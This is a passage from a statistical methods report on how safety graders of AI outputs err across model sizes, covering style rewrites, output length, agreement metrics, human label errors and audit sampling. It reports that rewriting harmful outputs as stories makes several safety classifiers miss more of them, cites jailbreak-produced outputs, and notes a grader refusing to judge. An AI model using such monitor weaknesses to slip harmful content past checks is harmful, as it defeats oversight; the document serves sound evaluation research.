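Some graders refuse to judge certain outputs. In *UDHRBench*, Fanar's built-in safety filter made it refuse disproportionately often when judging violations. In one setup, Fanar's false negatives outnumbered its false positives by about twenty to one, although the filter was only part of the reason.

If the study counts these refusals as "safe", each refusal to judge an unsafe output becomes a false negative. Dropping the refused outputs also biases the rate. Suppose the true rate is 5% and the grader refuses to judge 20% of unsafe outputs and 1% of safe ones. Of 10,000 outputs, 400 unsafe and 9,405 safe ones remain. Even if the grader labels all of these correctly, the measured rate is 4.1%. If only the largest model writes answers detailed enough to trigger the filter, its measured rate alone will fall.

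### Writing style

Style can change a grader's errors even when the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-labelled outputs, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bullet list, a formal news item and a story. Human annotators labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. Rewriting the outputs as stories had the largest effect on grader errors.

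| Grader | False negatives, original | False negatives, story | False positives, original | False positives, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the graders missed more harmful outputs and wrongly flagged fewer safe ones. Llama Guard showed the opposite pattern, so we can't assume a change in style will affect every grader the same way. Bullet lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four.

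The HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise in false negatives is the largest that any of the style changes caused. If the behaviour were rare, though, this rise would affect the measured rate less than the change in false positives. At a true rate of 5%, switching from the original style to stories would lower the measured rate from 25.3% to 16.5%, and fewer false positives would account for 7.6 points of that 8.8-point drop. These are rough estimates, because each error rate comes from only 50 outputs and the change in false positives from just four of them. Eiras and colleagues did not test whether models of different sizes prefer different styles.

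Graders may also be more lenient towards text that resembles their own. This would raise false negatives and lower false positives for the models that write most like the grader, possibly the largest ones if the grader is a large model. The leniency towards a grader's own family in *aipsy-judge* and CAREBench fits this idea, but models in one family also share training methods and safety policies, which could explain it instead. A better test would be to rewrite the same outputs in the grader's style and check whether its errors change, much as Eiras and colleagues did when they rewrote outputs as stories.

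A trained detector can perform worse on text from a model whose writing it wasn't trained on. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors of harmful text, TRACE and the earlier Kelp, on models of about 8 billion parameters. Kelp's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916 on Llama's completed answers when they trained it on Llama's writing, but 0.605 when they trained it on InternLM's. In similar tests, TRACE's score fell by at most 0.055, so the drop on unfamiliar text depends heavily on the detector.

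### Evidence from models of different sizes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* comes closest to testing whether grader error changes with model size. The researchers took 100 harmful requests and collected outputs from Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B, using plain requests and several methods of getting past the models' safeguards. To compare graders fairly, they selected 2,746 of their 6,642 human-labelled outputs so that half the outputs from each combination of model and method were harmful. On this set, four graders were right only slightly more often on average than the 50% expected from random guessing.

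The graders' accuracy also depended on which model wrote the output. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. When half the outputs are harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so these figures correspond to a J of −0.10 and 0.16. Plain requests were among the hardest cases to grade for Llama but considerably easier for Gemma. An error rate measured on one model's answers to a prompting method may therefore not hold for another model's, even with the same grader.

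Accuracy also varied with the type of harm. The paper suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to detect than explicit violence. If a larger model refuses violent requests but still writes propaganda, the grader's sensitivity will fall because the remaining unsafe outputs are harder to catch. This is another conjecture, since the study did not track the mix of harms across model sizes.

The near-random accuracy was measured only on outputs that a StrongREJECT grader had already flagged, so it does not describe how these graders perform on ordinary outputs. The safe outputs in the sample were all false positives from that grader, and easy cases, such as plain refusals, were mostly missing. StrongREJECT may also have selected different kinds of output from each model, which would affect the comparison between models.

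With that limitation, the researchers found outputs from smaller models slightly harder to judge. This is the opposite of the running example, in which the grader makes more mistakes on the large model. Accuracy on a balanced sample doesn't show which kind of error caused the difference, and we can compare sizes within a family only for the two Gemma models.

No published study appears to have measured a safety grader's false-positive and false-negative rates across several sizes of one model family. Researchers who need those rates will have to measure them for each model.

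### Length as a cause of harm and of error

An answer's length can affect both whether it is harmful and whether the grader misjudges it. A longer answer has room for more instructions, so it may be more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. It also contains more text that a grader could mistake for something harmful. If large models write longer answers, the measured rate of harmful answers could rise for either or both reasons.

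The best evidence on length and grader error comes from Garg and colleagues, who studied two streaming detectors, TRACE and Kelp. These detectors monitor a model's internal activations while it writes and can flag an answer at any point. The researchers sorted safe answers by length into five equal groups. On S-Eval, one of two datasets, most of the false positives from both detectors were in the longest group. The pattern was less consistent on the other dataset, WildGuard.

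An overall error rate can hide a concentration of errors in long answers. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, and more than half of those mistakes are in the longest fifth of the safe answers, its false-positive rate is above 12.5% for that fifth and averages less than 3.2% for the rest.

Streaming detectors have a particular reason to make more mistakes on long answers. TRACE's running risk score can only rise:

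risk after t tokens = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ)

A token is a word or part of a word, and q is the risk that the detector assigns to each token. If every token in a safe answer had a risk of 0.1%, the total risk would reach 26% after 300 tokens and exceed 50% after 693. With a threshold of 50%, the detector would flag a safe answer of 693 tokens but not one of 300.

Most safety graders read a finished answer once, so these results may not apply to them. But a similar problem arises when researchers split long answers into sections and count the whole answer as unsafe if the grader flags any section. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of safe sections and its errors are independent, a safe answer with five sections has a 9.6% chance of being flagged.

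Output length alone could explain the running example. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of short safe outputs and 9% of long ones, whichever model wrote them.

| Model | Short share of safe outputs | Long share of safe outputs | Overall false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.875 × 1% + 0.125 × 9% = 2% |
| 70B | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0.125 × 1% + 0.875 × 9% = 8% |

Model size has no direct effect on the grader here. The large model's false-positive rate is higher only because it writes more long answers.

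In this example, adjusting for length by comparing short outputs with short ones and long outputs with long ones removes the false trend. The true rate is 5% at both lengths, so the measured rates within each length group are the same for both models.

But the same adjustment can remove a real trend. Suppose instead that 10% of long answers are truly harmful, compared with 2% of short ones. Short answers make up 87.5% of the small model's outputs and 12.5% of the large model's, and the rest are long. The grader's sensitivity is 80%, and its false-positive rates are still 1% for short answers and 9% for long ones.

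| | 1B model | 70B model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 points |
| Measured rate | 4.3% | 14.4% | 10.1 points |
| Measured rate, adjusted to an equal mix of lengths | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0 points |

The unadjusted trend is too large, but the adjusted trend is zero even though the large model actually produces unsafe outputs three times as often as the small one. The adjusted trend compares the models only when their answers are equally long. That could be useful to someone who plans to limit output length, but it doesn't describe how the models behave without a limit. Grader labels alone can't distinguish this case from the earlier one, because in both cases the two models have the same measured rates within each length group.

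Researchers can avoid the problem by using output length to estimate the grader's errors, not to adjust the trend itself. They use human labels to find the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate within each length band. They then subtract the band's false-positive rate from its measured rate and divide by J, the band's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. The measured rate is 2.58% for short outputs, which gives (2.58% − 1%) / 0.79 = 2%, and 16.1% for long outputs, which gives (16.1% − 9%) / 0.71 = 10%. Weighting these results by each model's own mix of lengths gives the true rates, 3% and 9%.

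This calculation assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models' outputs within a length band. Researchers can check this by comparing the two models' rates within each band, if the audit includes enough long outputs from the small model and short outputs from the large one. If the rates differ, the bands may be too wide, or another property of the outputs, such as style or coherence, may be affecting the grader. In either case, the study needs separate error rates for each model within each band.

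## What agreement with human labels does and does not show

Researchers usually use percent agreement, Cohen's kappa or balanced accuracy to summarise how well a grader's labels match human labels. None of these can show on its own that a trend across model sizes is real.

### Three ways to summarise the comparison

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the grader and the human give the same label. If we treat the human label as correct, percent agreement equals accuracy.

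Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the two-by-two table at the start of this report, the grader and the humans agree on 97.1% of outputs. The humans flag 5.0% and the grader flags 5.9%. If each flagged outputs at random at those rates, they would still agree on 89.7%, because both would pass almost everything. Kappa is therefore (97.1 − 89.7) / (100 − 89.7) = 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

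Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.89 for this grader. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it carries the same information as Youden's J on a scale where random labelling scores 0.5.

| Measure | Are individual labels correct? | Is one model's rate correct? | Is the change between models correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Yes, for outputs like those in the audit set | Gives only a maximum error | Gives only a maximum error |
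| Kappa | Partly | No | No |
| Balanced accuracy | Partly | No | Shows how much a true change shrinks, if error rates are equal |

Percent agreement limits the error in a measured rate because each wrong label changes the count of flagged outputs by one. If a grader agrees with the humans on 97.1% of a model's outputs, its measured rate for that model is off by at most 2.9 percentage points. In the running example, agreement is 97.1% on the 1B model and 91.4% on the 70B model, so the measured change between them could be wrong by up to 11.5 points. The actual error is 5.7 points. Both figures are too large for a behaviour with a true rate of 5%, because they exceed the rate itself.

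Balanced accuracy provides no such limit. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity has the same balanced accuracy as one with 98% sensitivity and 80% specificity. At a true rate of 5%, the first would measure 5.9% and the second 23.9%.

### Agreement and kappa depend on the true rate

If a grader has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity on every model, its agreement with human labels and its kappa still change with the true rate.

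| True rate | Percent agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 20% | 92.0% | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 5% | 94.3% | 0.55 | 0.875 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 0.22 | 0.875 |

Agreement rises as unsafe outputs become rarer because this grader labels safe outputs more accurately than unsafe ones. Kappa falls because the agreement expected by chance rises from 50% to 93%. A researcher would therefore conclude that the grader works best or worst on the models that misbehave least, depending on whether they looked only at agreement or only at kappa.

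Real data can show the same effect. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 matching answers were "yes". Rearranging the matches into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77, while agreement stayed at 88%.

Some safety researchers choose kappa because they believe it handles rare behaviour well. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers conversations with users showing signs of psychosis, gives this reason for preferring kappa to F1. Its kappas for individual faults ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, but part of that range could reflect how common each fault was rather than how well the graders recognised it.

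*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced. One measure it uses instead is prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which for two categories is twice the proportion of agreement minus one. For the grader in the table, PABAK rises from 0.75 to 0.89 as the true rate falls from 50% to 5%. PABAK does not fall as kappa does, but it has the same problem as percent agreement.

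A difference in kappa between model sizes therefore does not prove that the grader's error rates differ. In the running example, kappa falls from 0.72 on the 1B model to 0.44 on the 70B model because the grader wrongly flags more of the large model's outputs. But kappa would also fall to 0.44 if the grader's error rates stayed the same and the true rate dropped to 1.1%.

A stable kappa doesn't rule out differential error either. Another grader could have the same kappa on both models even if it misses many of the small model's unsafe outputs but catches nearly all of the large model's, while wrongly flagging a few safe ones.

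| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 3% |
| Percent agreement | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Kappa | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Measured rate | 3.0% | 7.6% |

Agreement is high, kappa is identical, and the measured rate is two and a half times as high on the large model.

### A grader that never uses one category

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) describes a grader that was useless despite high agreement. Eight graders used the same instructions to sort the same responses to harmful requests into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. There were 900 responses from each target model. Bin Safi compared the other graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which served as a fixed reference but not as ground truth.

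Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of the answers from Gemma 3 12B, with a kappa of 0.45. It labeled none of the answers as compliance. Of the 128 answers that the reference grader labeled as compliance, Llama labeled 96 as evasions and 32 as refusals.

Refusals made up 71.6% of the reference labels, which explains most of the agreement. A program that always answered "refusal" would have come within 6.4 points of Llama's score. Kappa looked moderate because it also reflected Llama's ability to separate refusals from evasions. If we merge every category except compliance into one, agreement rises to 85.8%, but kappa and J are both zero.

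Across the eight graders, the highest measured compliance rate was 22 to 25 times the lowest non-zero rate on each of the two main sets of answers. Most of this spread came from three graders with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and without them the highest rate was 2.0 to 2.7 times the lowest. A grader like Llama would measure almost no compliance at every model size, even if true compliance changed steeply with size.

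A higher kappa would not have guaranteed a better result. On answers from Phi-4-mini, Llama reached 87.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 but identified only 2 of the 41 answers that the reference grader labelled compliant. Another 123 empty answers raised both figures because a fixed rule labelled them as refusals for every grader.

Bin Safi recommends printing how many times each grader used each category. These counts require no human labels, and 180 evasions beside zero compliances is a clear reason to read some of the evasions. The formal version of the check compares graders only when at least one of them uses a category for 10% or more of the answers. It could not be applied to compliance on Phi-4-mini, where no grader used that category for more than 8.6% of the answers, so it is least useful for rare behaviour.

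### Consistency is not accuracy

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders in about 541,000 judgements. The graders chose between two answers rather than labelling outputs as safe or unsafe, so their error rates do not transfer to safety studies.

Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pairs of answers again, with a reliability of 0.992. But it favoured answers in one position, which won about 69% of the time rather than the 50% expected from an unbiased grader. Repeating judgements can reveal random variation but not mistakes that the grader makes every time.

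On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human preferences, the graders' raw agreement with humans was 79% to 85%, and their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third. Chance agreement at that rate cannot fully explain the gap, because 85% raw agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. The two measures probably cover different cases, since the raw agreement figure excludes comparisons that humans called ties, while kappa appears to include them.

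They recommend making kappa the headline figure. But when measuring a trend in a rare unsafe behaviour, kappa would change with the behaviour's true rate, as would the measure it replaces. Results from one dataset may also not hold on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but only the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct rather than which one people prefer.

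A grader can agree with human labels without judging the quality it is meant to judge. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), graders built to ignore that quality still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues argue that a measure for choosing graders should not change with the true rate, should not depend on which outcome counts as positive, and should reflect errors on both safe and unsafe outputs. Balanced accuracy meets all three conditions. Percent agreement and kappa fail the first. F1 fails all three because it does not count true negatives.

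Their simulations support this choice most strongly when the behaviour is rare. When positives fell from about half of the human-labelled set to 0.5–5%, the loss from choosing a grader by accuracy more than doubled, while the loss from choosing by balanced accuracy rose only slightly. Adding human labels beyond about 1,000 to 2,000 brought little improvement.

Balanced accuracy gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which is not always best for detecting a trend. In one example, Collot and colleagues compare a grader that has 20% sensitivity and no false positives with one that has 25% sensitivity and a 2.5% false-positive rate. They prefer the second because its balanced accuracy is slightly higher (0.61 against 0.60).

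Suppose each grader scores 1,000 outputs from a model with a true rate of 5% and 1,000 from a model with a true rate of 10%. The cautious grader would measure 1.0% and 2.0%, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. The other grader would measure 3.6% and 4.8%, a difference of 1.3 standard errors, because its false positives add noise. For rare behaviour, a low false-positive rate can matter more than a small advantage in balanced accuracy.

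The case for balanced accuracy also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same across the models being compared. Measuring balanced accuracy separately for each model is an improvement, but the error rates can still differ when balanced accuracy is the same. If the grader in the running example had 86% sensitivity on the 70B model instead of 80%, its balanced accuracy would be 0.89 on both models. The measured rate would still rise from 5.9% to 11.9% with no change in the true rate.

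Fiedler makes the same point about J, treating a near-zero difference between two models as necessary but not sufficient for applying the same grader error rates to both. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear sign that the two models should not share error rates. In mathematics, the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero (−0.25 to 0.02), yet the grader ranked the two models in the wrong order.

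### Errors in the human labels

Counting human mistakes as grader errors can badly distort all these measures when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and human annotators miss 10% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones. They would flag 640 outputs, of which 450 are unsafe. A perfect grader would flag only 450 of those 640 outputs, so its sensitivity would appear to be 70%.

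Vague definitions are one source of error. In *BanglaShield* (2026), two automated graders agreed on 81.9% of 24,267 responses when deciding whether a model had behaved correctly, but on only 48.2% when deciding whether it had complied. This was mainly because they interpreted "complied" differently for partial or redirecting answers. Human annotators can have the same difficulty. Bin Safi abandoned an initial round of 100 human labels because the categories had no clear place for some answers, such as an explanation of how to protect card data in reply to a request to steal it.

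Decisions about such cases can change the results considerably. After Claude Opus 5 had labelled one set of answers, Bin Safi ruled that these protective answers were evasions rather than refusals. This ruling raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 points, and two further revisions brought the total increase to 16.3 points. The compliance rate rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%. If large models give more protective answers than small ones, this ruling could create or remove a trend in refusals without affecting the trend in harmful compliance.

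Even with clearer categories, annotators disagree. Under Bin Safi's revised guidelines, one pair of annotators agreed on 85.0% of the answers they both labelled (kappa 0.80), and a different pair, working on another set, agreed on 78.9% (kappa 0.70). These figures are rough because each pair shared only about 40 answers. Human labels also gave compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% from the reference grader on the same answers. Some of that gap may come from the instructions rather than from grader error, because annotators judged whether the person got what they asked for, even briefly, while the graders checked for specific, usable detail.

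Experts can also disagree about the right label. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three professional examiners marked 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. One examiner's kappas with the other two were only 0.38 and 0.29, while three language models averaged 0.71 with each other. Most of the difference came from three answers on a point the regulations did not cover. On the other 12, the examiners agreed with each other almost as much as the models did.

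Expertise matters more when annotators must decide whether technical instructions would work. A lay annotator may recognize that an answer looks complete and willing, but not that a chemical recipe is useless. If larger models write useless answers that are more convincing, lay labels could show a rise in usable harmful help that expert labels would not.

Length may also affect human accuracy. Bin Safi told annotators that labelling 100 answers would take about 75 minutes, or 45 seconds per answer, including writing a short reason. At 250 words a minute, a person can read fewer than 190 words in that time, so anyone keeping to that pace would have to skim long answers. Annotators could take breaks, and Bin Safi did not measure fatigue.

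If large models write longer answers and annotators skim them, the annotators may miss more of the large models' unsafe outputs. Suppose a small model and a large model both have a true unsafe rate of 5%, and annotators miss 10% of the small model's unsafe outputs and 30% of the large model's. The rate measured from human labels would falsely decline from 4.5% to 3.5%. An audit that treated those labels as correct would wrongly assign a perfect grader a false-positive rate of 0.5% on the small model and 1.6% on the large one, because the grader would flag the unsafe outputs that the annotators missed.

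### What majority votes can repair

When each output has several human labels, researchers can take the majority. If three annotators are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Mu used one dataset built this way, with three annotators per output and a reliability coefficient of 0.82.

Voting helps only when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. If an output is so misleading that each of three annotators has a 60% chance of labelling it wrongly, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. Unclear instructions or a shared gap in knowledge can have the same effect. If large models produce more outputs like this, the majority label will be less accurate for those models.

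### What latent-class models can repair

A latent-class model treats the true label as unknown. It uses the labels from several annotators or graders to estimate both the true label and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. Dawid and Skene used this approach in 1979 to estimate the error rates of several observers.

The standard version assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether an output is unsafe, one labeller's mistakes tell us nothing about another's. For two labellers, this gives:

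share flagged by both = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × true rate + false-positive rate₁ × false-positive rate₂ × (1 − true rate)

Similar equations describe the other three combinations of labels. Fitting the model finds the error rates and true rate that best reproduce the observed shares.

Labels from two labellers on one set of outputs are not enough to estimate the labellers' error rates. The shares of outputs with each of the four possible pairs of labels must add up to 100%, so they supply only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the true rate). In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that a second population can solve the problem. If the labellers have the same error rates in both populations, the second adds three more numbers but only one more unknown, its own true rate.

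*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions for this method. The true rates must differ between the populations, each test must perform equally well in both, and the tests must be conditionally independent.

These conditions make the method a poor test for false trends. Researchers who use a small and a large model as the two populations must assume that the true rates differ and that the grader's error rates do not, but these are the two things they are trying to find out. If the true rate is the same for both models, the second population adds no useful information.

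Veterinary researchers have run into both problems. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* describes a plan to treat live animals and abattoir animals as separate populations. But the two groups had similar infection rates, so the researchers combined them and relied partly on prior assumptions about the tests. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of livestock in Tanzania, calls equal performance across populations "difficult to meet".

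With three labellers, researchers do not need a second population. The eight possible combinations of labels give seven independent frequencies, enough to estimate three sensitivities, three specificities and one true rate. Researchers can therefore fit the model separately at each model size, without assuming that error rates are equal across sizes.

The estimates still depend on the assumption of conditional independence. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, this assumption often fails when tests work in similar ways or when severe cases are easier for all of them to detect. Ignoring the dependence can bias estimates of both the error rates and the true rate.

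Automated graders may share many of their mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three language models judging legal reasoning agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but their agreement did not reflect the human consensus. As an extreme case, suppose three graders gave identical labels to the 70B model's responses in the running example, including the same false positives. A latent-class model could fit those labels perfectly with an estimated error rate of zero for every grader and an estimated true rate of 11.6%, when the actual rate is 5%.

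Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing labellers that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a human expert, a fine-tuned classifier and a prompted model. They can also add terms for shared errors, as the Tanzanian study did, but each term is another unknown to estimate. These terms cannot correct the errors that arise when all the labellers misunderstand a definition in the same way.

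## Sampling outputs for a human audit by model size and length

Researchers need human labels on outputs from every model to find out whether a grader errs more on some models than on others. When the behaviour is rare, most labels in a simple random sample go to safe outputs that the grader did not flag. In the running example, the grader would flag about 12 of 200 random outputs from the 1B model, and about 10 of the 200 would be unsafe. A stratified sample makes better use of the same number of labels. Researchers sort the outputs into cells, draw a chosen number at random from each cell, and weight the labels so that each cell counts in proportion to its actual size.

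The audit samples outputs from cells defined by model size, output length and grader verdict. Model size is the comparison of interest, and length can affect both harm and grader error. Verdict is useful because all false positives are among the flagged outputs and all false negatives are among the passed ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a similar two-stage design, in which the grader labels every output and humans label a subsample that includes more of the kinds of output on which the grader predicts human ratings poorly.

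Researchers can use a grader's verdicts to define the cells even if the grader is inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about grouping outputs by a model's stated confidence. The estimates are valid because researchers sample at random within each group and weight by group size, so a poor grader makes the cells less informative but does not bias the result.

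### Drawing the sample

1. Finish generating and grading before drawing the sample. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), researchers drew 60 answers for an audit before all the results were in and did not redraw later, so the late answers had no chance of selection.
2. Audit the label that the published rate uses. Some graders combine several decisions into one label. As *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out, most of those decisions could be correct while the way they combine is not.
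3. Put every output in exactly one cell, such as "70B, long, flagged", and count the outputs in each cell. Outputs without a usable verdict need cells of their own.
4. Fix the number of labels per cell, then draw that many outputs at random and save the random seed.
5. Record each cell's sampling probability, which is the number drawn divided by the number in the cell. Drawing 50 outputs from a cell of 200 gives a probability of 25%.
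6. Weight each label by the inverse of that probability. Here, each label stands for four outputs.

Researchers should fix the numbers in step 4 before they see any human labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested designs that used a first batch of labels to decide where to collect the rest. With both batches pooled, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

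### What happens without weights

Suppose researchers audit 100 flagged and 100 passed outputs from the 1B model. A typical result would look like this.

| Grader verdict | All outputs | Audited | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Outputs per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 590 | 100 | 68 | 32 | 5.9 |
| Passed | 9,410 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 94.1 |

Without weights, the grader appears to catch 68 of 69 unsafe outputs, a sensitivity of 98.6%, and to flag 32 of 131 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 24.4%. With weights, the 68 caught outputs represent about 401 and the one missed output represents about 94, so the estimated sensitivity is 81%, compared with a true value of 80%. The 32 false positives represent 189 of about 9,505 safe outputs, or 2.0%, and the true rate is 2%.

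Weighting removes the bias but cannot make up for missing information. The sensitivity estimate depends on a single missed output, and the number of missed outputs the audit finds varies by chance.

| Missed unsafe outputs found | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 81% |
| 2 | 20% | 68% |
| 3 or more | 9% | 59% or less |

Two models with the same true sensitivity could easily have estimates of 100% and 68%. The estimated false-positive rate is much more stable and would usually fall between about 1.4% and 2.6%.

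### How many labels an audit needs

The number of labels needed depends on which error rate might differ and by how much. The table shows the sample size needed per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column assumes a simple random sample and a true rate of 5%.

| Difference to detect | Outputs of the relevant kind per model | Random outputs to label per model |
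|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, 2% against 8% | about 200 safe | 220 |
| False-positive rate, 2% against 5% | about 590 safe | 620 |
| False-positive rate, 2% against 4% | about 1,140 safe | 1,200 |
| Sensitivity, 80% against 95% | about 75 unsafe | 1,500 |
| Sensitivity, 80% against 90% | about 200 unsafe | 4,000 |

Detecting the false-positive difference in the running example therefore takes fairly little human review, even with random sampling, and sampling by verdict takes even less. Researchers already know that the grader flagged 590 outputs from the 1B model and 1,160 from the 70B model, so they mainly need to estimate what share of those flags is wrong. By reviewing 30 flagged outputs from each model, they could estimate the six-point difference to within about 2.3 points, provided that a separate sample confirms that nearly all passed outputs are safe.

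Neyman allocation, a standard rule for dividing labels between cells, gives more labels to cells that are large or whose labels vary a lot. A cell in which nearly every output is safe needs few labels for its size, because the next output labeled will probably be safe too. The next table compares four ways of using 200 labels to estimate the 1B model's true rate of 5%.

| Method | Flagged outputs labelled | Passed outputs labelled | Standard error |
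|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 12 | about 188 | 1.5 points |
| In proportion to cell size | 12 | 188 | 1.1 points |
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 1.0 point |
| Neyman allocation | 44 | 156 | 0.9 points |

The best split of human labels between flagged and passed outputs depends on which error rate the audit is estimating. About 93% of the labels should go to flagged outputs when estimating the false-positive rate, and about 93% to passed outputs when estimating sensitivity.

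Neyman allocation also requires researchers to know how much the human labels vary before they have collected any. A small pilot can provide an estimate, but *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi showing that noise in the pilot can make the result worse than an equal split. Liu and colleagues instead used the grader's confidence to predict the variation. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase, compared with a proportional split. In the worst case, the grader was almost certain about its highest-scoring group of answers, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to five, although humans had rejected 23% of the answers in it.

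Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a proportional split, which is sensible for estimating an average. In the running example, though, it would leave only 12 flagged outputs for studying false positives. Sampling equal numbers per cell is a reasonable compromise when researchers care about both false positives and false negatives.

### What 1,200 labels can estimate

For example, an audit of four model sizes, three length bands and two verdicts has 24 cells. At 50 outputs per cell, it needs 1,200 labels, or 300 per model. The table shows what these labels could estimate, with approximate 95% margins, if the smallest and largest models have the error rates of the running example and the length bands have similar numbers of outputs and similar error rates.

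| Quantity | Labels that mainly determine it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| One model's false-positive rate | 150 flagged | 2% ± 0.5 points, or 8% ± 0.9 points |
| One model's false-positive rate in one length band | 50 flagged | 2% ± 0.8 points, or 8% ± 1.6 points |
| Missed unsafe outputs in one cell | 50 passed | About 0.5 found |
| Missed unsafe outputs from one model | 150 passed | About 1.6 found |
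| Missed unsafe outputs from all four models | 600 passed | About 6 found |

This layout can show whether false positives increase with model size and whether length explains the increase, but not whether sensitivity changes with size. Even a single sensitivity figure for the whole series would depend on about six missed outputs, and it would not measure differences between models. Researchers would have to label about 2,800 passed outputs from the 1B model alone to find 30 missed ones.

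A second grader can reduce that number somewhat. Suppose it flags 470 of the 9,410 outputs that the first grader passed, including 60 of the 100 unsafe ones. Researchers can then split the 9,410 outputs into two cells, those the second grader flagged and those it passed. With 200 labels divided optimally between the cells, the standard error for the number of missed outputs falls from 68 to 53. The gain is modest because 40 unsafe outputs remain among the 8,940 that both graders passed.

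Adding more variables, such as type of harm, soon leaves too few labels in each group. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 100 labels spread over 40 groups left 30 of the groups with two labels each, and halving the number of score bins gave more accurate estimates. *ProactBench* (2026) acknowledges that its human-rated items, about four for each combination of model and test condition, are too few to measure agreement for each model, and claims only that its grader is good enough for aggregate comparisons.

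Researchers also have to analyse the labels separately for each model. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) audited 1,000 of 19,405 papers and used the results to calculate one correction factor for all of them. Even with that many labels, a single factor cannot show whether error rates differ between groups.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how good overall agreement with humans can hide grader errors that create a false difference between groups. Six LLM graders scored 860 real student essays on four topics, and the analysis averaged their scores for each essay. The audit used human ratings of 30 random essays per topic, and agreement pooled across topics looked good (weighted kappa 0.66). The graders' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but human ratings of all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The graders had scored essays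 on one topic 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale. The audit had sampled each topic separately, but its single agreement figure did not show how grader errors differed between topics.

### Length bands fixed in tokens or set for each model

Researchers can define length bands with the same token limits for every model, or split each model's outputs at its own quantiles, for example into a shorter half and a longer half. The choice affects how to interpret differences between models.

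In the earlier length example, the grader's errors depend only on length, and 12.5% of the 1B model's outputs are long, compared with 87.5% of the 70B model's. The two kinds of band would give these false-positive rates.

| Length band | 1B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
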